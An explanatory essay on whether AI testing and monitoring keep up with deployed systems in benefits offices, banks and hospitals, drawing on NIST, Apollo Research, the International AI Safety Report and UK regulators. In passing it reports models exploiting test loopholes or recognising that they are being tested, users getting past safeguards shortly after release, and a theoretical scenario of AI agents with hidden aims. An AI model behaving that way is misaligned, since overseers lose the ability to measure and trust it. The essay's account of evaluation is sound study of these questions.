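# Whether AI evaluation and monitoring can keep pace with capable systems in health, finance and public services

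## How AI systems are tested before release and monitored in use

AI evaluation is the structured testing of what an artificial intelligence system can do or how it behaves, usually before release. Monitoring is any measurement of the system once it is in use. Two parties share this work: the developer, which builds the AI model, and the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or benefits agency, which puts it to use. A contractor often acts as an intermediary between them.

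Most of the AI systems discussed here are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and write answers to whatever a user types. They are harder to test than earlier software because they serve many purposes, laboratories replace them often, and they can answer the same question differently on different days. Since 2024, critics have argued that testing and monitoring are falling behind these systems in health care, finance and public services. Others have replied that the gap can be closed.

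### The model and the system built on it

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), by Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI), one of several government bodies that test AI, compares the model to an engine and describes the system as the whole product built around it. The product usually adds a store of documents the model draws on for its answers, filters on inputs and outputs, and sometimes tools that let the model act. The same weakness takes a different form at each level. A model that invents facts may make up a historical event. A customer-service chatbot built on it may make up a refund policy, and an agent, which acts through software with little human direction, may pay out the wrong refund.

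*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a benefits chatbot in Los Angeles. The company Nava built it by restricting a general language model to vetted sources on benefit rules. The chatbot cites those sources and answers "I don't know the answer" when a question falls outside them. Another firm then built it into the caseworkers' existing software. The model's developer could not have tested any of these parts before releasing the model, because they did not exist yet. For the same reason, Singapore AISI warns that a high place on a public leaderboard does not show that a model, or a product built on it, is fit for deployment.

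### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat and tests every system on the same questions. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions on California's version of SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. They took the topics from federal records of errors in past cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. Nava's chatbot correctly answered 85% of the questions used in the study.

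That figure measures how well the chatbot handles well-formed questions with one right answer among four or five. Real questions are less well formed. Evaluators are also drawn towards testing whatever a computer can mark, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, which has ten members, most of them national governments, advises evaluators to check a sample of automatic scores against human judgement. Scores can also mislead because a model may have met the questions in its training data or may find the answers online during the test.

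In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make the system break its own rules. One success proves that a weakness exists but gives little indication of how often ordinary users will run into it. A team that finds no weakness may not have tried the inputs that would expose one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run both kinds of test side by side with a third. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to stress it, and "field testing" to see how people behave with it in regular use. In the pilot itself, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications. Red-teamers tried to get a television guide to give away plot endings, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. Field testers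 merely wanted to learn about a series without having it spoiled. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk that the output is invalid or unreliable:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

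Each application did worst on a different kind of test. A tester who ran only the fixed prompts would have judged the travel planner nearly faultless. The evidence is limited, though, because each application had three to eight fixed prompts, and the testers' opinions influenced the other two columns but not the first.

A trial with users measures how well people perform with the system's help, ideally compared with a group that works without it. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 questions each. Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The rest saw a suggested answer beside every question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers got 76% right with the most accurate suggestions (96–100% correct) and 57% with the least accurate (53–73% correct). On the questions that caseworkers found easiest without help, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by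 two thirds. Caseworkers also often failed to follow good suggestions, scoring only 65% on hard questions even when every suggestion they saw was correct.

No benchmark could have produced those results, because they depend on when caseworkers believe the system's suggestions. The trial was limited, though, because the suggestions were simulated, the researchers asked participants not to look anything up elsewhere, and caseworkers thought only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

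A field study follows a system in real work. According to NIST, such testing can reveal what content people actually encountered and whom it helped or harmed. Chen and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers at six organisations for 14 weeks with Nava's chatbot. About 65% of those with access used it, averaging 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. It remained unclear whether the chatbot reduced their load, because the sample was small and too few people answered the final survey. Nava built the chatbot and also produced the report, and the accuracy gains it describes come from the experiment with simulated suggestions, not from the pilot. The listed outcomes cover caseworkers but not whether clients received more of the money due to them. A common weakness of field studies is that they show real behaviour but no one on site has the correct answers to compare it with.

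More specialised evaluations include agentic evaluations, which test how a system carries out long tasks with tools, and propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. Evaluation methods are still at an early stage. Giannella saw many applications of language models in public services but few general ways to evaluate them, Route Fifty reported in *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). When NIST invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". By August it had released a second draft, on how an organisation can build tests to suit its own purposes, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

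### Monitoring and its six categories

Even a good test before release takes place under controlled conditions, with a limited number of questions and people. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, therefore treats monitoring as a necessary complement. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement from the moment a system goes into at least partial operation, whether continuous or once a year. The report derives six categories of monitoring from three workshops with more than 250 participants and from 87 papers. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

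| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A hospital compares a monthly sample of AI-drafted discharge letters with the patients' records |
| Operations | Whether the service stays up and responsive | A bank logs outages and response times of its customer assistant |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | An agency counts how often caseworkers correct a draft before they send it |
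| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A bank searches its logs for attempts to extract another customer's data |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | An agency checks that every refusal letter states its legal ground |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide effects downstream | A state compares the rate of wrong answers between language groups across all its offices |

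The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an assistant that keeps quoting last year's income limit has both a functionality problem and a compliance problem. A deployer whose dashboard shows no problems may also be monitoring only the second row, since uptime is far easier to measure than the correctness of advice. The workshops did not settle who should do the monitoring, and NIST lists many obstacles to it.

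### An invented example: the benefits assistant

The following case is invented, though its parts resemble those of the Los Angeles chatbot. A laboratory sells access to a general language model. A contractor uses the model to build an assistant that answers questions about food benefits. A state agency puts the assistant on its website, and a regulator supervises the agency.

Before release, the laboratory runs benchmarks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and its red team tries to get the model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The laboratory has no test on this state's benefit rules, so the contractor tests the assembled assistant on 500 questions from the state manual. It answers 460 correctly, or 92%. The agency asks twenty employees to play claimants for two weeks, and checks the privacy terms and whether blind users can operate the page. The regulator reads the agency's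 risk assessment, which has the contractor's results attached, but runs no tests itself.

Once the assistant is live, the laboratory sees traffic volumes and warnings of abuse. The contractor sees the conversations but not what claimants do afterwards. The agency sees application forms, decisions and appeals, but cannot match them to conversations because the website does not require a login. The regulator sees complaints and once a year audits a sample of decisions against the forms on file.

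In March the laboratory replaces the model with a newer one that scores higher on all its benchmarks. When a claimant mentioned the cost of travelling to a doctor, the old version first asked about the claimant's age and any disability. The new version replies, without asking, that such costs do not count. That is right for most people, but elderly and disabled claimants may deduct these costs, which can raise their benefit. Three of the contractor's 500 questions concern such claimants. If the contractor repeats its test, the score falls from 92.0% to 91.4%, well within the sampling error of about 1.2 points. If the same share of 30,000 monthly conversations goes wrong, 180 people a month receive false advice.

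The claimants leave the travel costs off their forms. The agency then decides each case correctly on the facts it has, and the audit finds every decision in order. Hardly anyone complains, because claimants who have never heard of the deduction don't know they missed it. Every party's records are accurate, but no party has a record linking the assistant's answer to the form and the form to what the law allowed. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that describes the same problem in real systems, where developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information.

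### What makes a sector high-stakes

The people harmed in that example need the money for food. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), on the same California programme, notes that errors in these decisions can leave applicants without access to basic subsistence. Paying them later does not undo the missed meals. In medicine, a wrong dose can cause irreversible damage, and a family that loses its home because of a bank's error may not get it back.

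Failures in these sectors can cause severe harm, as they can in cars, but the people affected also have little choice. A patient in an emergency ward does not pick the hospital's software, and a claimant cannot take her case to another agency. Often the person affected deals only with someone who relies on the AI system. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), on an assistant for staff in behavioural-health organisations, gives the example of false information about eligibility for Medicare (the US health insurance programme mainly for older people) that could mislead the people those staff serve.

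Because of this dependence, the law imposes a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others, or related duties to treat people fairly and give reasons. Counties in California, for instance, must send applicants a notice with the legal basis for each decision. These duties bind the hospital, bank or agency even when the fault lies in a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Some systems in these sectors, such as a program that books a hospital's meeting rooms, have none of these features and are not high-stakes.

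### Four conditions for keeping pace

The question of whether evaluation and monitoring "keep pace" is too vague to answer without specific conditions that someone can check for each system and use.

1. **The test reflects the task in use.** An evaluator can lay the test questions beside a sample of real conversations and look for what is missing. The contractor's questions came from the manual, and claimants do not write like the manual. The wider issue, whether a test measures the quality it claims to measure, goes by the name of construct validity.

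2. **The test still tells better systems from worse.** The differences between systems must exceed the error of measurement. They no longer do when all the leading systems score near the top, which evaluators call saturation. They may also vanish inside an average, as the travel-cost error did among 500 questions.

3. **The result arrives before the release or update it concerns.** Here one need only compare dates. The contractor's 92% described a model that the laboratory had since replaced. Studies with people are slow by nature: Gosciak and colleagues ran their experiment between May and July 2025, and their paper bears a date in March 2026. They had foreseen the problem, and varied the accuracy of the suggestions by hand so that the findings would still apply to later and better chatbots.

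4. **Failures in use come to light before they have done much harm.** The measure is the number of people whom the failure reaches each month, multiplied by the number of months from first failure to discovery. At 180 people a month, an error that survives until someone notices it a year later has misled 2,160. How many are too many depends on the use, since a bank can refund a wrong fee after a month and a hospital cannot take back a dose.

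## The case that testing and monitoring are falling behind

Critics argue that current practice fails the four conditions above, and some say the shortfall is growing. They include a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, a British research institute, academics, lawyers and staff at AI developers. Much of their writing concerns general-purpose models at release, so their evidence only partly applies to the products that hospitals, banks and agencies build on those models.

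### 2024: an immature science and too few tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for safety, argued in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024) that results depended too much on incidental details of the test. It cited research in which changing only the formatting of the prompt, the text a model receives, shifted the accuracy of some freely available models by up to 76 percentage points. The developer Anthropic had reported shifts of about five points from changes as small as labelling the answer options (1) instead of (A). Two laboratories can therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions.

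Safety testers often want to know the most a model can do, but a model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed once somebody finds a better way of asking. Apollo Research illustrated how much prompting matters with MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on it with a new prompting technique, but GPT-4 stayed ahead when both models used a different one. Within days, Microsoft had set a new record with a third technique.

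Apollo Research compared testing language models for dangerous abilities with aviation safety, and considered the tests still very young. Early in the twentieth century, aviation pioneers were trying to get aircraft to fly reliably. The industry settled on basic norms between about 1920 and 1950, but statistics and detailed regulation backed its safety standards only after about 1960. A mature test of a language model would support a statement such as "under normal use, the bad outcome occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases". Apollo asked for research grants, early contact between researchers and lawmakers, and statistical practices borrowed from older disciplines to help tests reach that standard.

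The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) supported the call but cautioned about "reinventing the wheel". Apollo itself had acknowledged that bias and fairness researchers had been evaluating systems for years. The formatting results also come from models of 2023 and earlier, so they don't show how sensitive current models are.

By July, criticism had shifted from how to measure AI systems to who decides what to measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. It found that testing was voluntary and that developers could pick tests that suited their models or train the models on the test questions. Outside testers struggled to get access unless they already had a relationship with the company. Interviewees said that results did not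 always change a decision to release a model. Small later changes, such as further training on a customer's own data, could also override a model's safety features, so the version in use was no longer the one tested.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted tests designed around the needs of particular regulators, some with confidential questions. It also wanted regulators to have the power to block a release. It was confident that effort and rigour could overcome many of the problems. But of three uses of evaluation, it ranked exploring risks as the most workable at the time, followed by investigating a particular company. Mandatory testing before sale, which would protect the public most directly, came last. The sixteen interviews can show that practitioners see these problems, but not how common the problems are.

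Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (November 2024) uses its title term for the difference between the tests needed to make rigorous statements about safety and the tests that exist. Companies and lawmakers had already tied decisions to tests that nobody had written. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", but had not yet specified what those were. Existing tests were spot checks that covered a few of many scenarios. Building a single good test suite could take a small team months.

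Even a widely used test could be defective. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, contained a significant number that were underspecified or impossible to solve, and fixing it required many engineers to check problems by hand. A clean test result was also limited evidence that a model was safe, since users had found ways around the safeguards of almost every recent model within hours or days of release, after the developer's own testers had presumably failed to do so.

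Apollo Research gave three reasons to expect the gap to widen. A more capable model does more things, so there is more to test. It also does more complicated things, so testers must build whole tasks for an agent to carry out instead of relying on a list of questions. Finally, as test results begin to delay billion-dollar releases, companies will have more reason to dispute them, in court if necessary, and weak tests will not withstand the challenge. Apollo proposed funding the building of tests (running them may be only a tenth of the work), research on methods, and incentives that would create a market. It thought all this achievable but doubted it would happen before decisions were made.

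Apollo's evidence on coverage came from conversations with developers, testers and government bodies, which it described as less systematic than structured interviews. Apollo also builds such tests, so it stood to gain from the spending it proposed. The basic point had still reached the general press by the end of the year, when Pillay (2024) wrote in *TIME* that developers do not always know at first what their most advanced systems can do.

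### 2025: tests detached from use

Critics in 2025 worried more that tests measured the wrong thing than that tests were missing. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued that fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to judging how a product performs once people use it, and that case-by-case audits rarely scale. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, so the criticism came partly from within the industry. They cited an earlier review which found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with a system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context.

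Their remedy came from the history of other dangerous products:

- **Measure what happens in the world.** Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for the worst-affected group, males aged 12 to 17.
- **Revise what is measured.** Car safety first meant preventing drivers' errors, then building cars that protect their occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, protecting pedestrians and cyclists too.
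- **Build institutions.** The US Food and Drug Administration could run poison experiments that lasted years because a single agency had the staff and the money.

Weidinger and colleagues proposed a feedback loop between testing and monitoring AI. For example, if monitoring shows that users misapply computer code that runs correctly, the next benchmark should test whether the code is easy to understand as well as whether it runs. They also reported that running HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones, even though two companies waived their charges. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

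Two months later, *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argued that evaluation was not keeping pace with the speed at which AI was advancing and spreading. The paper distinguished first-order effects, the system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of its use. Benchmarks measure the first kind. In the benefits example, a wrong explanation of the travel-cost deduction would be a first-order effect, and claimants leaving money unclaimed as a result would be a second-order effect.

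Most benchmarks for generative AI also score one question and answer at a time, so they cannot measure how people interpret, rely on or act on the answers. Schwartz and colleagues recommended starting from the problem the deployer wants to solve, involving the people the system might harm, and then combining red teaming with field testing, a combination NIST had tried in its pilot. Theirs is a position paper with no new measurements. They also concede that a new community of evaluators would not remove practical obstacles such as the nearly endless variety of ways people use AI.

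### 2026: a shared diagnosis

In February 2026 the complaint appeared in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing the field has to a consensus document. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided its writing. The report defines the evaluation gap as the failure of tests before release to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in practice. This differs from Apollo's similarly named gap, because a developer could have every test on Apollo's list and still find that the results predicted little.

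Tests may overstate how useful a model is or understate how dangerous it is. A hospital has more reason to fear the first error, and a national security agency the second. Bengio and colleagues write that scores often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. They also judge that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models now more often exploit loopholes in tests or recognise that they are being tested.

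The report by Bengio and colleagues focuses mainly on risks at the frontier of AI capability, but one of its findings applies directly to hospitals and benefits offices. They find that current techniques reduce the rate of failures such as invented facts and misleading advice, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. They also note that policymakers have little information about how developers and deployers test and monitor their systems. They recommend no policy, but say that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, and may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

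*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026), a Stanford paper, considers evaluation from the perspective of organizations that deploy AI. In its opening case, a prominent law school was about to license a new AI platform when it found that the contract prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school, which had experts on AI governance and its own AI committee, got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard text that nobody had thought about. In a second case, lawyers at a leading firm tried out an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive.

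Ho and colleagues conclude from such cases that adoption is growing faster than evaluation, in law and well beyond it. They cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business in 2024, up from 55% a year earlier. US federal agencies reported 1,700 uses in 2024, more than double the number in 2023, and labelled more than 10% of them as affecting people's rights or safety. These figures show the growth of adoption, but there is no comparable count for evaluation, and the two cases from legal practice are anecdotes.

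Ho and colleagues propose a remedy that, unlike those of 2024 and 2025, needs little new law. They argue that federal rules on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and procurement already give agencies the authority to evaluate what they buy. White House budget officials have also told agencies to measure and monitor their AI systems. A contract that barred an agency from testing a system with serious effects on people's rights would conflict with the newer procurement requirements. But agencies lack independent evaluators and the money to pay them.

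Britain appears to have a similar weakness. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that the institute found limited evidence that current methods of checking AI in the public sector work, and a continued reliance on organisations assessing themselves.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends balancing common standards with tests adapted to local languages and uses, testing throughout a system's life, training examiners and explaining results to lay readers, fitting each test to the role of the developer or deployer, and involving many countries and groups in designing tests. The post gives its authors' views rather than the OECD's.

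The post cites the creation of AI safety institutes or similar bodies in 11 jurisdictions as evidence of momentum. Its account of the gap comes from the International AI Safety Report, so it adds no independent confirmation. It also assigns none of the steps to a particular body and sets no dates, so it is hard to tell whether anyone is carrying them out.

### The argument in premises

No single critic sets out the whole case. Assembled from their writings, it runs as follows:

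1. Developers, buyers and officials rely on tests before release when they decide whether to use a system. (Empirical.)
2. Those tests do not reliably predict how the system will perform, or what harm it will do, in use. (Empirical.)
3. As systems become more capable, adequate tests become more numerous and more expensive to build. (Empirical, though so far argued more than measured.)
4. Models change, and organisations adopt them, faster than anyone can complete such tests. (Empirical.)
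5. Monitoring after release does not catch the missed failures before they do serious harm. (Empirical.)
6. Nobody should expose people who have little choice to a system whose risks remain unknown. (A value judgement.)

If all six hold, many hospitals, banks and agencies are using AI on evidence that does not justify it, and their number will grow.

The argument depends most on premise 2, and a review of 445 benchmarks bears on it. Premise 5 has the least support in these writings, because Weidinger and colleagues and the Ada Lovelace Institute recommend monitoring as the answer to weak tests and do not show that it fails. The claim that monitoring is falling behind therefore needs other evidence, such as the obstacles NIST collected from its workshops. People who accept the other premises can still dispute premise 6, because a benefits office that waits for proof leaves claimants with the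 current service and its errors.

### The mismatch of speeds

Premise 4 is about how quickly the lead in AI capabilities changes compared with how long evaluation takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capabilities. In 2026 it found that first place on that index had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A clinical trial or an audit takes months. The Los Angeles pilot lasted twice as long as the median stay in first place, and the experiment with simulated suggestions took about six times as long from start to publication.

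The seven-week figure, however, reflects competition among developers. A hospital does not replace its software whenever one of its supplier's competitors takes the lead, and the new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. A bank that can keep using the old model can also keep relying on the old test results. Deployers need to know how often the model inside their own product changes, which Epoch AI's index does not measure.

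Speed does matter when the supplier replaces the model without asking, as the laboratory did in the benefits example. It also matters to a buyer choosing among current models, because most published trials will be of earlier versions.

The rapid replacement of AI systems also weakens the comparison with medicine and cars. Reports of heart inflammation could accumulate and lead to a new dosage because the vaccine stayed the same from month to month. Weidinger and colleagues argue that generative AI is harder to evaluate than other products because its uses are open-ended, its answers vary and people form relationships with it over time. A product is also harder to evaluate if it changes while reports are still coming in.

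### Three claims that critics run together

People who say evaluation is "falling behind" may mean that the methods are poor, that they are getting worse relative to what AI systems can do, or that good methods exist but go unused. Each can be true without the others, and each calls for a different response.

Poor testing methods would remain a problem even if developers never released another model. The evidence for this problem is the most concrete: scores change with formatting, some test problems can't be solved by anyone, and test suites cover only a few scenarios. Some of that evidence predates current models, but Bengio and colleagues reached a similar judgement about research published up to late 2025. The appropriate response is research on methods, which Apollo asked for in January 2024.

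Showing that methods are getting worse relative to capability requires measurements from at least two dates, such as how well tests predicted performance in use in 2024 and again in 2026. The critics offer possible mechanisms instead of such measurements. Apollo Research explained in 2024 why the gap between methods and capability might widen, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that testing had become harder, which is the closest thing to a confirmed prediction in this literature. Methods may have improved a good deal over those two years and still have fallen further behind. If so, more research may not be enough, and the remaining options are faster testing or slower release.

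The third claim is about conduct. Field studies and randomised trials are old methods, and the law school's obstacle was a clause in a contract. Under 6% of evaluations considered human interaction. Weidinger and colleagues use this figure to show that the science is immature, but it fits the third claim at least as well, since researchers have long known how to observe people using a machine. The response to this claim is a duty to test, and the access and staff to do it.

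In the invented benefits case, the contractor's total score did not show the travel-cost error. A list of the questions whose answers had changed from right to wrong would have included the three about elderly and disabled claimants. The contractor could have made that list with existing methods, but it needed to assign someone to the task.

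## The case that they can keep up, and the case for pacing releases to match

Most of the critics' opponents dispute what follows from weak tests, and hardly any defend today's tests. Some hold that regulators can judge results without following each model. Others expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly enough to learn as they go. A third group expects AI to take over much of the checking. A fourth accepts most of the critics' case and would slow the release of new models until testing catches up.

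### Judging results instead of models

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers. In *AI and the FCA: our approach*, it says it plans no extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing frameworks. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, gave the reason in June 2026: "Legislation will never keep up." PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) reports that he would keep detailed rules in some areas but thought traditional rule-making would no longer work in others.

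The speed that critics complain about is therefore a reason to leave the law alone. A rule that prescribed a particular test for a particular kind of model would soon be out of date, but a rule against misleading customers applies to clerks, leaflets and language models alike, and still applies after the supplier changes the model. British financial law also requires firms to assign each important area of the business to a senior manager, who answers personally for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. That manager has a reason to find a test that fits the product, or to refuse the product, even if the regulator doesn't know which model it uses.

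In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including firms that had deployed AI before deciding who was in charge of it. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA proposed no new rules and repeated that firms remain responsible for what happens to customers who use AI-supported services. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a joint statement by four British regulators, including the FCA and the competition authority, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Separate guidance from the competition authority adds that buying the agent from a supplier does not transfer that responsibility.

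According to Legal 500, Jonathan Hall spoke in November 2026 of a "new age of delegation" but held that neither delegation nor its main risk was new. Hall was an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system. The risk, which economists call the principal-agent problem, is that whoever acts for you may know more than you do and want something different. Banks have always faced it with their traders, and have learnt to cap traders' positions, have other staff check the trades and tie pay to later results. Hall wanted AI agents to comply with existing rules and did not ask for new ones. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability.

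Hall had also warned in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) that AI trading agents could make markets brittle and pursue aims that conflict with the public good.

The firms like the approach. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, at which most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Several wanted risk managers to spend less effort on a model's inner workings and more on testing and limiting what the whole system does. Regulated firms tend to prefer flexible rules, so their support is weak evidence that customers are safe.

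The weak point of an outcomes-based regime is that somebody has to notice the bad outcome. A manager personally responsible for the hypothetical benefits assistant would have seen nothing wrong, since every record was in order. Her liability gives her a motive to look for problems but doesn't help her find them. British officials seem to recognise this. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants "more extensive model testing" before and after release, as well as better incident reporting, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*. An outcomes-based regime settles who must arrange evaluation and monitoring, but it still needs both.

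A regime that holds each firm responsible separately also has trouble dealing with harm that no single firm causes. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents which respond alike to the same trigger could amplify a market shock. Their agents could all sell at once even if every bank followed the rules. She said that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the speech as a possible change of course for the Bank after years of insisting that existing frameworks sufficed. The Bank is considering switches that would halt trading across a whole market, but Breeden said only that better frameworks "may be needed", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores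 trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

In January 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm. The Bank rejected the charge and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

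The economist Markus Brunnermeier disputes the comparison with human delegation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026). When a trader hides a loss from his manager, both understand what a loss is, and an auditor can find the fact the manager lacks. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent may instead follow a decision rule that nobody can translate into human concepts. He calls this "asymmetric understanding" and concludes that people could not detect an agent's wrong aims from outside, let alone write a contract against them. His paper is theoretical and offers this as a scenario to prepare for. A defender of outcomes-based law can also reply that a court need not understand why an agent mis-sold a loan to see that it did. That reply works for frequent, visible harms but works badly for a rare disaster, because the disaster has already happened by the time a court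 has an outcome to judge.

Two narrower objections concern the named manager. In *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, Rundle (2026), a lawyer who advises on the regime, complained that the FCA's published examples do little to clarify what it expects. This casts doubt on whether liability leads to good testing, since a manager who cannot tell what counts as reasonable may do too little or refuse useful tools. Mondaq's *AI Governance* reports that Kate Jones, who heads the forum through which the four British regulators cooperate, cautioned that a person who can do a task will not necessarily be able to supervise an AI system doing it.

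Some services also fall outside the regime. Rathi told the Treasury Committee in October 2026 that AI tools that give general information without recommending anything to a particular person are not regulated. Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong account of how pensions work may have no regulated firm to hold responsible.

### Slow adoption as time to learn

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that critics judge AI's pace by the wrong measure. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may have very large effects, but that these will spread over decades and through institutions that people control. In their account, researchers improve the methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start to use the products, and whole industries eventually reorganise to make good use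 of them. A leap in the first step does not immediately produce the last. Factory owners, for example, needed about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. When they wrote, organisations that used software to predict, for example, who would fall ill or commit a crime still relied mostly on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had reason to be cautious. A tool that the software company Epic sold them to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases on the wards. A critic would cite the same tool as proof that tests don't predict how well a tool works in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such failures are part of why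 hospitals are slow to hand over decisions, and that the delay gives doctors, insurers and regulators time to find out what works.

More recent evidence comes from a Bank of England and FCA survey of British financial firms, published in October 2026. It found that 86% of 196 firms used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the 2024 survey covered a different set of firms. Of the 105 that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, but Legal 500 notes that most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% of the firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Firms have adopted AI quickly but given up control slowly, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control more than the adoption rate alone suggests, at least among the firms that chose to answer.

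Similarly, participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that cautious risk departments may delay AI deployment, though they disagreed about whether so much caution was necessary. Several added that legally required data-protection assessments slowed them down.

Slow adoption may not give enough time, for three reasons. First, control can pass to agents quickly once firms have installed them. Breeden observed that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks, but warned that this could soon change. Second, a careful decision to adopt a product covers only the model inside it at the time, as the benefits agency found. Third, time to learn is useful only to those who measure results. If nobody compares an assistant's advice with what claimants were due, the agency will learn no more from ten years of slow adoption than from one.

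In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out the limits of their claim in a statement of common ground with people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both groups accepted that AI remains a normal technology for now, but that it would stop being one if somebody soon built and deployed a system able to do nearly everything people can do. Both also favoured transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, so even the best-known argument for patience is not an argument against more testing.

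### AI systems as testers and monitors

Much of the critics' case rests on a shortage of experts to write the questions, mark the answers and read the logs. The third reply is that AI removes this bottleneck, and does so faster as models improve, because more capable models are better at testing, even though they are also harder to test.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to judge alone. For example, in Petri, a tool Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays a user and holds many simulated conversations with the model under test, a second model scores the transcripts, and researchers read the worst ones. Regulators have begun to consider similar approaches. Rathi said that the FCA was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, where financial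 firms trade with each other. Computer Weekly reports that the Bank of England is experimenting with simulations, alongside Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of trading agents would make them herd.

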